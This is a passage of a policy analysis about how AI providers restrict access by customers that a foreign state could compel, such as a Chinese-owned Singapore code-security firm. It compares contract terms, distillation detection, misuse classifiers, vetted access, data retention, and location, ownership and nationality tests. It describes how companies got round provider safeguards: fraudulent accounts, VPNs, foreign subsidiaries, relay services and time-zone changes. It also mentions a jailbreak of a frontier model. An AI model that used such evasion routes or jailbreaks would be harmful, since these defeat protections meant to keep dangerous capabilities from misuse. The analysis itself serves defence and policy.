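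| "We will list every law that makes us, our parent or our clients report findings to a state, and tell you within five days if the list or our ownership changes." | The provider still learns about published laws and most share sales, because neither is normally secret. |
| "A director will confirm each month that no state has demanded findings, access or changes to our product, directly or through our parent." | The director may be able to stop confirming. Whether that is lawful depends on the country. |
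| "Either of us may pause access at once without giving a reason." | The provider can act on a suspicion, and firm A can stop producing findings without mentioning an order. |
| "We will contest or narrow any demand where we lawfully can, disclose the minimum, and tell you as soon as the law allows." | Firm A may reduce the loss, but the provider learns about it late or never. |

Deletion and the limits on access are the strongest of these terms, because firm A carries them out before any order arrives. They are also the easiest to break by accident. TikTok, for example, mistakenly told the Irish regulator that it stored no European data in China. The contract should therefore let an outside auditor inspect firm A's storage and access records, perhaps twice a year. A secret order might also stop the auditor from speaking, but it could not undo an earlier inspection.

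The promise about changes in ownership fills a gap in the standard terms. Anthropic forbids customers to assign their contracts without consent, but if firm A's owners sell their shares, the contract stays with firm A. If the new majority owner were Chinese, the firm would breach the ownership rule, but the terms do not expressly require anyone to announce the sale.

The right to pause matters because a provider can use it without accusing the customer of anything. Under many contracts, a provider that suspects compulsion would otherwise have to identify a breach by a customer that has done nothing wrong. If either side can start a pause, firm A also risks less by being honest, especially if the provider agrees to restore access once the danger passes.

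### Confirming that no order has arrived

The monthly confirmation is a private version of a warrant canary, a regular statement that a company has received no secret order. It relies on the idea that a gag rule can more easily stop a company from revealing an order than make it sign a false statement. If the director stops signing, the provider can infer that the customer may have received an order.

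A court might not accept this distinction. The two companies would have agreed in advance what silence means, so staying silent could count as telling the provider about the order. A state could also tell the director to keep signing. In Australia, it is an offence to disclose that a warrant for a journalist's communications data exists or does not exist, so even a truthful "none" can be illegal. A director with relatives in China would also be taking a personal risk for the provider's benefit. The provider should take local legal advice first, and the contract should let the director stop signing without penalty.

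The wording also has to cover standing legal duties, which apply without an order, so the director should separately confirm that no finding has gone to a state under a reporting law.

A missed confirmation will usually mean that the director forgot. The invented 5% yearly chance of an order used earlier is about 0.43% a month. Suppose that a gagged director stops signing half the time, and that a director under no order forgets in 2% of months. Only about 10% of missed confirmations would then be due to an order. If a reminder resolves 95% of the forgotten ones, and a gagged director ignores it, about 68% of those still missing would be due to an order. A provider could therefore send a reminder after the first missed date and pause access if the director doesn't answer within a day or two.

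Monthly confirmations help more when the state has seized an API key than when it has demanded a description of a flaw. The invented five-year risk given earlier for a seized key, about 9%, would fall to about 4.4% if confirmations halved the chance that the provider stays unaware. But an order that arrives at a random point in the month comes on average two weeks before the next confirmation, and by then officials will have read any flaw description they demanded on the first day. Only deleting the description before the order arrived would have kept it from them.

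## What usage records show about technical restrictions

Unlike a promise to delete findings, which works only if firm A keeps it, a technical restriction runs on the provider's machines, so firm A can't switch it off even if ordered to. Providers use seven main kinds of restriction, and each protects only some of the five things a state could demand: stored prompts and outputs, use of the account, findings, material for distillation, and changes to the customer's product.

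| Restriction | How it works | What it can protect | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location block | Refuses connections from unsupported places | The account, if officials use its key from such a place | Anything firm A does or stores in Singapore |
| Volume limit | Rejects requests above a set number | Material for distillation; the account, against heavy use | A single valuable finding |
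| Withheld feature or model | Keeps the account from reaching it | Findings, because the model never produces them | Earlier findings, and those from other tools |
| Misuse classifier | Blocks dangerous requests or answers | The account, against use in attacks | Requests that look like normal work |
| Distillation monitoring | Looks for patterns across many requests | Material for distillation | Outputs that firm A collected for its own reasons |
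| Limits on storage and place of processing | Delete the provider's copies or keep them in one country | The provider's copy of prompts and outputs | Firm A's copy |
| Revocation | Disables the key | The account, from then on | Everything firm A has kept |

None of these technical restrictions stops a state from ordering firm A to change its own product, though revoking the firm's API access would disable the parts that call the model.

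### Anthropic's distillation counts

Most of the public evidence on how these restrictions perform comes from distillation campaigns. Providers monitor for distillation by comparing requests, because each may look innocent by itself. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. One such request is ordinary, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest distillation. In February 2026 the company combined patterns like this with network records and request metadata to attribute campaigns to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. When it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

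Anthropic later reported larger counts. In a letter to two US senators dated 10 June, it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, September 2026) gave new figures for Alibaba and four other laboratories. The daily averages below are calculated from the company's totals.

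| Laboratory | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Not stated (February account) | Over 150,000 | |
| Moonshot | Not stated (February account) | Over 3.4 million | |
| MiniMax | Not stated (February account) | Over 13 million | |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million | 640,000 |
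| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |

Alibaba did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the letter. Anthropic's February announcement includes no reply from the three laboratories it named. In September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA made similar accusations against six Chinese companies, and China's commerce ministry called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). OpenAI has also suspended Alibaba-linked users over suspected distillation.

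The counts show that a provider can notice use on this scale, but not how much it missed. At least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges in the later Alibaba figure were absent from the June letter. Either Alibaba's daily traffic more than tripled after 5 June, or Anthropic had at first recognised only part of it. Anthropic reports a peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, so the first explanation is possible, but an outsider can't tell which is right.

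Totals for banned accounts have the same weakness. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026) and 11.4 million in the following six months, according to its July 2026 update. The roughly eightfold rise could reflect more abuse or better detection, and many of the bans probably had nothing to do with distillation.

The counts also do not show that any state ordered the campaigns. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports that American agencies said the Chinese government was "likely" aware of them. That does not mean the government ordered them, since a laboratory that wants to catch up with its rivals has reason to copy them without being told to.

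Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude. These included surveillance footage from a user probably affiliated with the Chinese military, and work on a case management system for a Chinese police bureau. This is slight evidence against close state direction, since it is hard to see why a government would order its companies to send such material to an American firm.

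### Why firm A would look different

The laboratories were detected largely because of their fraud. If a state compelled firm A, the firm would still have one account, in its real name and paid for with its own card, so it would not show the same signs of fraud.

Firm A might also set off a false alarm. Anthropic's warning signs include a large volume of requests on a narrow subject, with a highly repetitive structure. A code-security firm that sends thousands of source files with the same instruction to look for flaws fits that description. A provider would have to learn firm A's normal traffic patterns before it could recognise a change.

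Volume limits, however, work better on firm A than on the laboratories, because firm A has only one account to cap. If all of Alibaba's roughly 25,000 accounts had been active throughout the period in the letter, each would have sent about 26 requests a day. One programmer could send that many in a morning, so no reasonable cap on a single account would have stopped the campaign.

Location blocks are weaker, though they would stop an official who tried to use firm A's key directly from Beijing. Google has conceded that geography is a limited barrier, according to The Next Web, and Anthropic's records support this. In a 30-day sweep of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found roughly 35 separate research projects using Claude, most of them ordinary civilian science. The Free Press Journal, citing the Financial Times, reports that some Chinese companies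 reached Claude through foreign subsidiaries and cloud platforms. Firm A's staff are in Singapore, so a location block would not stop them.

### Tighter defences and where the traffic went

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new measures had cut the number of reasoning tokens distillers extracted by around 90% to 99%. Reasoning tokens are the pieces of text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported the reduction as 10- to 100-fold.

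Distillers want a model's reasoning because it is better training material than the answer alone. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, reports a test in which Anthropic trained models on outputs from Claude Opus 4.8. A model trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Claude now gives customers summaries. The test shows that summaries are worse for copying, but without the same model's score before training, it doesn't show that they are of little use.

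Anthropic can measure only the distillation it recognises, so the fall could partly reflect traffic that has become harder to spot. But some outside evidence suggests that the defences worked. In December The Information reported that Chinese companies had turned to Google's Gemini 4 models after Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their protections. Faisal (2026), *Chinese AI Firms Are Now Distilling Google's Gemini 4*, summarises that report and adds that OpenAI had put the average success rate for extracting protected reasoning at 0.2%, down from 54%. Google is banning suspicious accounts, and the gains from distilling Gemini have reportedly been limited so far.

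This is good for Anthropic and OpenAI but less so for anyone worried about total copying. A state that controlled firm A could also move to a provider with weaker restrictions.

The defences also required some developers to update their software, and Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of paid traffic. Since 24 September it has again charged for requests that certain safeguards block, to make repeated attempts expensive. The charge also applies to honest customers whose requests are blocked by mistake.

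### Testing misuse classifiers

A misuse classifier is a program that reads requests or answers and blocks those in forbidden categories. Providers also train the model itself to refuse. Both safeguards matter more as models improve. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as its first model with "critical" cybersecurity ability, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance.

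*Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreaks, requests designed to get past a model's safeguards, in OpenAI's tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each of ten attempts had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.915^10, or about 59%. The real chance should be lower, because separate classifiers check the same traffic and early attempts can draw attention to the account. OpenAI also makes the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher-risk.

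Published error rates for honest users are scarcer. OpenAI gives none for Astra, but warns that its safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including work that seems unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that when this happens in the chat product, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but through the API the task stops. 许 reports that Anthropic's classifier for distillation wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests. At that rate, a customer that sent 4,000 requests a day would lose at most four.

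But a restriction with a small average effect can still heavily burden a few customers. In June 2026 Anthropic announced safeguards against using Claude Fable 5 to develop competing models. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If every organisation sent the same amount of traffic, about 30% or more of the requests from those few would be affected. A classifier for software flaws would similarly affect mainly companies like firm A.

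Those safeguards also made the model less effective without notice to the user. Restricting firm A this way would be dangerous, because if the model searched less thoroughly for flaws without the firm's knowledge, the firm might assure its clients that unsafe code was safe. If the model openly refused, the firm would at least know to use another tool.

### What classifiers cannot judge

The five biology cases in Anthropic's September report show where classifiers do and don't work. In one, a researcher outside the United States was studying how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on the stronger models block the most dangerous work of this kind, so the researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which could offer mostly clerical help. Similarly, Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because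 its staff judged their safeguards to be weaker. A restriction on the best model is therefore less effective if the same account can use an older model that is nearly as capable and less protected.

In two other cases, researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, largely for medical purposes. The classifier allowed most of this work, as Anthropic intended, because it targets known biological weapons. The same methods could produce a painkiller or a poison. Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't reliably identify a user's intent in such work, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users.

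Firm A is an even harder case. Its staff may have entirely good intentions, and no classifier can detect from a request to find a flaw whether firm A will pass the answer only to its client or also to a ministry.

### Vetted access

Under vetted access, a provider blocks certain abilities by default and allows them for customers it has vetted. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, Astra could at launch help ordinary users with defensive tasks such as secure code review, but not with creating exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. OpenAI planned to allow advanced security work first for a small group of testers and then for more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

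There is some evidence that withholding a model helps prevent distillation attempts. Anthropic has seen none against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which is open to the general public, while seven laboratories targeted its generally available models. Few other restrictions have as good a record. It is less clear how well vetting works. OpenAI did not say in its announcement how many applicants it wrongly admits or rejects, and a provider might never discover that it had admitted a company that later received a secret order.

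Allowing defensive work such as code review while blocking offensive work such as writing exploits also does too little to reduce compulsion risk. That restriction makes sense when the worry is a customer who wants to attack someone. But if firm A uses code review to find an unknown flaw, a state would want the description of that flaw, and its intelligence service could write the exploit itself. For a customer like firm A, the provider would have to block the search for flaws as well.

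### Monitoring needs records

A provider that checks each request as it arrives and keeps nothing afterwards can block a plainly dangerous question, but it can't recognise a pattern that builds up over weeks. OpenAI says it has improved how its safeguards handle context across conversations and widened what its monitoring takes into account for high-risk users. Improving this kind of monitoring requires a provider to keep more information about past use.

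Many business customers want zero data retention, under which a provider agrees not to keep prompts and outputs once it has answered. In May 2026 Anthropic investigated a platform that served dozens of life scientists, some at military institutions, in regions where Anthropic doesn't sell Claude. The platform had used a zero-retention service to hide the content of requests. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners that offered zero retention. Anthropic now considers some data retention necessary for safe access to advanced biology.

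A state can also demand the usage records, though usually not the same state that could compel the customer. China could demand firm A's copy of a finding, while the United States could demand Anthropic's. If firm A deleted its findings weekly, it would hold only two or three at any time, but a provider that kept the same exchanges for 30 days would hold about ten. Weekly deletion is a clear improvement for someone worried about China, but firm A's clients might also worry about the United States and see the provider's records as a second, larger archive.

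The requests that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded show how sensitive a provider's records can become. They contained working passwords for a Russian government database and internal code from large Chinese companies. Anthropic did not ask for this data. It says it shares intelligence with authorities where appropriate.

Restricting where data is processed only partly helps a customer worried about state orders. According to Anthropic's *Data residency*, a customer can keep the model's processing in the United States, for 1.1 times the normal price, or allow it anywhere available. Stored data can only be kept in the United States, so the setting does nothing for a customer that fears American orders.

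A better compromise is for a provider to store metadata, such as network addresses and the timing of requests, for a year and the text for a month. Anthropic attributed the February campaigns largely through metadata. At 4,000 exchanges a day, the text archive would hold about 120,000 exchanges instead of 1.46 million. This would help less with biology or software flaws, where investigators often have to read the text to know whether there is a problem. The provider could keep text for longer only when a classifier has flagged the exchange, but those are also the exchanges a state would most like to read.

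### What remains after revocation

Revocation can be very fast. 许 reports that Anthropic banned some distillers' accounts within two hours of an attack beginning. At the peak of the Alibaba campaign, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day, an average of about 70 per account every two hours. That many exchanges would be almost worthless for distillation, but even one could be enough for firm A.

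The laboratories and proxy services often regained access after being banned. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. The operator of the biology platform also returned within days. Firm A would find it much harder to return, because it has a registered name, staff and clients. Revocation is more final for an honest company than for a dishonest one, so there is reason to use it carefully.

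Closing accounts does not recover transcripts that have already been harvested. Anthropic says Alibaba used such transcripts to help train three versions of its Qwen models. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, had bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude from intermediaries that logged them, so closing SenseTime's own accounts would not have cut off the supply.

That trade also suggests that an honest customer's archive is more useful for distillation than one would expect from its ordinary, unplanned prompts, since SenseTime was willing to pay for other users' conversations. Firm A's archive would be smaller than a reseller's and would usually contain only summaries of the model's reasoning, but a laboratory might still want it.

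### A tiered design for firm A

Tiered access lets a provider combine these restrictions without refusing firm A altogether, much as Microsoft gives partners with a legal duty to report flaws less information and shorter notice. Suppose firm A has 40 engineers who each send about 100 requests a day, or 4,000 in total. A provider could offer three levels:

| | Starting level | Higher level | During a review |
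|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Firm A has a Chinese parent and has not shown who can open its findings | An auditor confirms that the parent's staff cannot open findings and that firm A deletes them after a week | The owner or the use of the account changes |
| Ordinary coding help | Yes, including repairs to flaws that staff already know about | Yes | Yes |
| Automated search for unknown flaws | No | Only in code from clients it has named | No |
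| Creating exploits | No | No | No |
| Daily limit | 6,000 requests | 6,000 requests | 4,000 requests |
| Provider's records | Metadata for a year, text for a month | The same | The provider keeps existing records until the review ends |

A cap of 6,000 requests a day leaves firm A room for busy days. At that rate, the firm would need about 13 years to match the 28.8 million exchanges in Anthropic's letter, but only 25 days to match DeepSeek's 150,000. The cap therefore prevents a large distillation campaign but not a small one, so the provider would still have to watch for unusual patterns.

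Withholding automated searches protects findings the most. A model that helps repair one function may still notice a flaw in the next, but firm A would come across such flaws occasionally instead of finding ten serious ones a month. The provider should apply the same limits to every model the account can reach, or firm A's engineers could switch to an older one.

Any change in who controls the firm should trigger a review, including a new shareholder, whether a person or a company, with 25% or more. So should a change in use, such as staff connecting from a new country, volume that stays near the cap, or searches in code that belongs to no named client. Such searches are one of the few signs that might reveal officials giving firm A's staff a list of targets. They would also produce false alarms, since most commercial software contains free components that no client owns, so the provider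 should ask for an explanation before assuming that the staff are working from such a list.

During the review, firm A keeps its coding help, and the provider tells it exactly which features are off. If the alarm is mistaken, the firm loses a few days of automated searches rather than its whole business, so the provider can more easily act on weak evidence.

The higher level still carries a risk, because a state could order firm A to pass on each new finding, and neither the audit nor the weekly deletion would prevent that. A provider that can't accept that risk should keep firm A at the starting level. Firm A would then have good reason to buy the missing feature from a competitor, and the restriction would protect the software's users only if the competitor also withheld the feature.

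## What happened under different access rules at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Anthropic refuses to supply Firm A because a company in China holds 60% of Firm A's shares, but Firm A can turn to OpenAI and Google, which sell to Singapore companies with Chinese owners. The three providers have dealt with many of the same companies under different rules, and in the summer of 2026 the US government briefly imposed its own rule on Anthropic. Their experience gives some idea of who each kind of rule keeps out and who gets round it.

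### Location tests at OpenAI and Google

In June 2024, OpenAI warned developers in China and other unsupported places that it would block their API traffic from 9 July. Because the block depended on location, firm A's engineers in Singapore would have kept their access, while a British engineer whom firm B sent to Shanghai for a week would have lost it during the trip.

OpenAI still blocks direct access from mainland China, according to The Next Web's summary of a July 2026 Financial Times investigation. Elsewhere it accepts some customers with Chinese owners, if it can apply its safeguards there and monitor how they use the models. OpenAI says a company's nationality should not by itself decide whether it gets access. Google offers its AI tools in Singapore and Hong Kong, under policies that forbid distillation.

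Both providers supply the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's 1260H list of firms that the US government accuses of ties to the Chinese military. The sales are still legal. American rules blocked direct access to a few of the strongest models but did not generally ban Chinese-headquartered companies, even those on the list, from using advanced AI software. Alibaba has asked a US court to remove it from the list, calling the designation "arbitrary and capricious".

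OpenAI's argument about misuse is reasonable, because a provider that knows who its customer is can watch the account and act on what it sees. In June, the month before the investigation appeared, OpenAI had suspended API access for Alibaba-linked users over suspected distillation and reported them to the US government. It is not clear whether these users belonged to the subsidiary that OpenAI was openly supplying. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, takes the opposite view, that Chinese companies should not have access to the most advanced models, regardless of where they log in.

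The argument is much weaker when applied to compulsion. If Chinese officials asked firm A's parent for the firm's archive of findings, OpenAI would see no sign of it on its own machines. Google's position is harder to defend on this point in Hong Kong than in Singapore, because Hong Kong is Chinese territory and a company there is easier for China's security services to reach than firm A is.

### Anthropic's ownership test

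Anthropic announced its ownership rule on 4 September 2025. It had previously restricted access by location, but found that companies from unsupported regions were getting access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. The new rule excludes any company whose ownership subjects it to control from an unsupported region, including those more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* reports that the rule also covers organisations that use Anthropic's models through a cloud service.

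Anthropic's main reason was that companies controlled from authoritarian places may be legally required to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. It argued that these companies would find this hard to resist wherever they operate and whatever their employees would prefer. US officials made much the same argument about Kaspersky.

But Anthropic did not cite a case in which a state had compelled one of its customers. It also said that excluded companies might build services for hostile militaries, or use distillation to compete with American and allied firms. The distillation concern would justify refusing a Chinese-owned company even if no law could compel the company to do anything. The rule is therefore weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks compulsion is.

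An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would affect revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). If that means $200 million a year, it equals the spending of 2,000 customers at $100,000 each. Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* reports that Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers at the time.

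The executive also expected competitors to win some of this business. If firm A switched to one of them, its findings would be as exposed as before, unless the competitor's model was worse at finding flaws.

### How Chinese companies kept using Claude

The loss in the low hundreds of millions was a forecast. The actual loss may have been smaller because some excluded companies kept using Claude. In July 2026, the Financial Times described several ways they did this.

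Ant Financial gave its employees corporate Claude accounts, which they reached through a company intranet connected to its Singapore entity. ByteDance instead let engineers expense personal Claude subscriptions, which they used through virtual private networks (VPNs) that disguise a user's location. OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude* attributes the details about ByteDance to five employees. Other companies used foreign subsidiaries with accounts on cloud platforms such as Microsoft's Azure. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*, these practices broke Anthropic's terms but reportedly did not break American or Chinese law.

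An ownership test should stop Ant's method, because the account belonged to a company and a search for that company's owner would have led to China. The Azure route is harder for Anthropic, because Microsoft deals with the customer and would have to make the search. ByteDance's method avoids an ownership test, because the account holder is a person with a credit card rather than a company with shareholders. Anthropic would have to find out who employs the person, or notice that the person is in China.

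Anthropic responded by looking for signs of location that a VPN does not hide, such as the time zone set on a user's computer. It also acted against "transfer stations", services that relay requests through Claude accounts abroad. The time-zone check has a gap for a customer like firm A, because Shanghai and Singapore keep the same time all year. The check can tell them apart only if the computer reports the name of its zone as well as the hour, and a user can change the time-zone setting in a few seconds.

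A ban also changes what a provider knows about its remaining customers. An honest firm A would read the rule and go elsewhere, while a company willing to disguise itself would stay. The provider would have no contract with that company under its real name, and so no promise from it to delete anything. OpenAI, by contrast, knows that it is supplying a subsidiary of Tencent and could ask that subsidiary to accept conditions.

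Suppose that 100 code-security firms like firm A want access, that one government could compel any of them, and that 20 would evade a ban. As in the earlier example, each firm has about 30 unrepaired flaws on file if it keeps its findings, or about 2.5 if it deletes them after a week.

| Provider's policy | Firms with access | Flaws on file at each | Flaws within the state's reach |
|---|---|---|---|
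| Sells to all, with no conditions | 100 | 30 | 3,000 |
| Sells to all that delete findings weekly | 100 | 2.5 | 250 |
| Bans all, but 20 evade the ban | 20 | 30 | 600 |

On these invented numbers, the ban is far better than selling without conditions and worse than selling with a deletion rule. The ban and the deletion rule do equally well when about eight of the 100 firms evade the ban. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the deletion rule, since it assumes that all 100 firms keep their promise and that no official orders them to forward each new finding. It also overstates the benefit of the ban, because the 80 firms that leave will probably find flaws with another provider's model. The three providers' standard terms do not require weekly deletion, so sales by OpenAI and Google to such firms would currently be closer to the first row than the second.

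### The November clarification and the passport problem

EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced an update to its rule on 8 October, effective 12 November, and called it a clarification of existing policy. Just before the update took effect, Russian news outlets reported that Anthropic was about to cut off employees of Russian companies, even those working abroad. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) says that the restriction was not new and that the lists of supported countries from May and November were identical.

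According to Meduza, Anthropic's rules now exclude anyone physically in an unsupported region, companies registered there, and those companies' employees in other countries. They also exclude companies in which people or organisations from such a region hold a controlling stake.

The present rule's wording is more explicit than the 2025 announcement, whose 50% example counted only stakes held by companies. The rule also counts stakes held by people, and it covers control without a majority. If a founder in Shanghai held 10% of firm A but most of its votes, a strict 50% test would not cover the firm, but this rule should. A parent with 49% might also count as controlling if nobody else held a large block. Anthropic can fairly call this a clarification, since the 2025 announcement already included ownership structures that subject a company to control.

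As written, the employee rule covers ByteDance's engineers wherever they are located. It is hard to enforce because Anthropic's identity check does not establish who a person works for.

Since April 2026, Anthropic has asked some users for an identity document, for example after access from an unsupported region or signs that someone is reselling an account. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026), one user says they passed a review with a Chinese passport but later lost access. Another passed on 31 October, faced a second review on 12 November and then lost the account. Others kept using Claude after showing Chinese passports. In October, Meduza had reported similar complaints from users with Russian passports.

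Citizenship is not a ground for exclusion, and some users with Chinese passports kept their accounts, which suggests that the passport alone is not enough to lose one. But the users who lost their accounts may not know why, and by 12 November Anthropic had not published the total number of checks or closures. A reviewer who has a person's passport but no information about their employer may be tempted to decide by nationality. A Chinese engineer who has lived in Toronto for ten years and works for a Canadian bank could then lose access under a rule intended for companies.

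OpenAI's approval rule for gateways and routers, which took effect eight days after Anthropic's update, left its location test as it was.

### The US order of June 2026

The US government had imposed an explicit nationality test five months earlier. Such a test grants or refuses access based on the user's citizenship, wherever they live or work.

On Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. Anthropic said the letter ordered it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign staff. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone within hours because it could not check users' nationality in real time, as The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) explains.

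*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts of the reason. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both the company and the government had got past Fable's safeguards in a way that could help make a cyber weapon work. He said the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic said that a tester had found a narrow jailbreak exposing a few minor weaknesses, which the government already knew about and which other public models shared.

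Neither account involves a customer that a foreign state had compelled. If the jailbreak was as serious as Sacks said, an American criminal could have used it too, so sorting users by citizenship was an odd remedy. Officials probably chose it because of the law they had available. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks the department probably relied on export rules, which treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. The department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without public consultation.

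Rozenshtein found this legal basis plausible but incomplete. Export rules fit a model's weights best, but API customers never receive the weights. A control on weights would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards. It is far from clear that using a model remotely counts as an export. The rules had not traditionally covered remote access, so the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend them to it. Rozenshtein also objected that the department had acted without published standards, on facts the two sides disputed.

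Anthropic called the order disproportionate, according to *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (Stanciuc, 2026). In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls that check users' nationality. Lo (2026) argued in *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI* that cutting off non-Americans would draw the rest of the world's attention to China's open-source alternatives.

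The order made no exception for allies. Firm B has British owners and staff, and a British judge reviews the state's notices, but the firm lost access to both models on the same terms as a company in Beijing.

Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. The government had lifted its controls on the model once new safeguards were in place. Anthropic, together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, also proposed a common framework for scoring how severe a jailbreak is. Mythos 5 had returned by early July, but only for some "trusted" American organisations.

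Anthropic got Fable back by strengthening a technical restriction, not by screening users by nationality, and Mythos went to a vetted group. Both measures address a jailbreak more directly than a nationality test does. They would not settle what to do about firm A, which can use a model exactly as its provider intends and still be compelled to hand over the results.

A narrower nationality test, limited to citizens of countries with broad compulsion laws, would partly address that problem. Chinese citizens have a personal duty to cooperate with intelligence work wherever they live, so the test would identify an employee of firm B in Manchester whom the ownership test misses. But it would also exclude many people whom officials will never contact, and it would pass a Singaporean manager at firm A who takes weekly instructions from the Chinese parent.

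### China's own restrictions

Chinese companies and officials have also been limiting who uses which models. From 10 July 2026, Alibaba barred its employees from using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026). That was a month after Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of distillation.

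Meanwhile, China's commerce ministry had spent the previous month meeting Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) about possible restrictions on foreign access to the country's most advanced models, three people familiar with the discussions told Reuters. The Straits Times, relaying the Reuters report, said the talks covered both closed and open-weight models and that officials raised the possibility of making leaks of AI technology an offence under national security law. The limits might apply only to future models, and it was not clear when or whether they would take effect.

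In May, a group of Chinese legal experts discussed a tiered system for open-source AI. Developers of basic tools would only have to file paperwork, more advanced technology would go through a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay inside China or remain unpublished. This resembles the tiered access that American providers offer, except that a state would set the tiers.

If China adopts such limits, firm A could be denied access by both sides. Anthropic would treat it as Chinese because of its parent, while Chinese regulators might treat it as foreign because it is registered in Singapore. Firm A would then have a strong reason to move its work to its parent's offices in China, where it could use the parent's models. That move would increase the compulsion risk the access rule was meant to reduce, because the state could reach the firm's findings much more easily there.

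The Chinese government has a good substitute for much of what a customer's ordinary API key offers, because Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came close to the leading American models at a fraction of the cost. Mythos is probably an exception. Two of Reuters' sources said Chinese officials were deeply worried about its ability to exploit software flaws, and that worry would give the government some reason to want access.

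### The three tests compared

| | Location test | Ownership test | Nationality test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | OpenAI's block on mainland China | Anthropic's rule of September 2025 | US order of June 2026 |
| Honest customers it excludes | Everyone in a blocked place, including visiting staff of foreign firms | Firm A and other Chinese-controlled companies that would never receive an order | All foreigners, including firm B's staff |
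| Risky customers it misses | Firm A; VPN users | Staff with personal accounts; firms whose Chinese owners lack control | Americans who work for a Chinese parent company |
| Cost to the provider | Sales in blocked places | Low hundreds of millions of dollars, by Anthropic's forecast | Two models offline for everyone, one of them for 19 days |
| Enforcement | Automatic, but easy to evade | Needs ownership records and help from cloud platforms | Needs a verified passport for every user |

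The ownership test comes closest to measuring who can give a customer instructions, and it is the only one of the three that excludes firm A without also excluding firm B. It burdens fewer people than the nationality test. Its main weakness in practice has been enforcement, which could improve. The location test's main weakness is that it doesn't measure who can give a customer instructions, so even a perfect version, immune to VPNs, would approve every firm like firm A.

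A provider can use more than one test, as Anthropic does, but it then refuses every honest customer that any one of the tests would exclude. A provider that already tests for location and ownership and bans employees of excluded companies would refuse even more honest customers if it added a nationality test.

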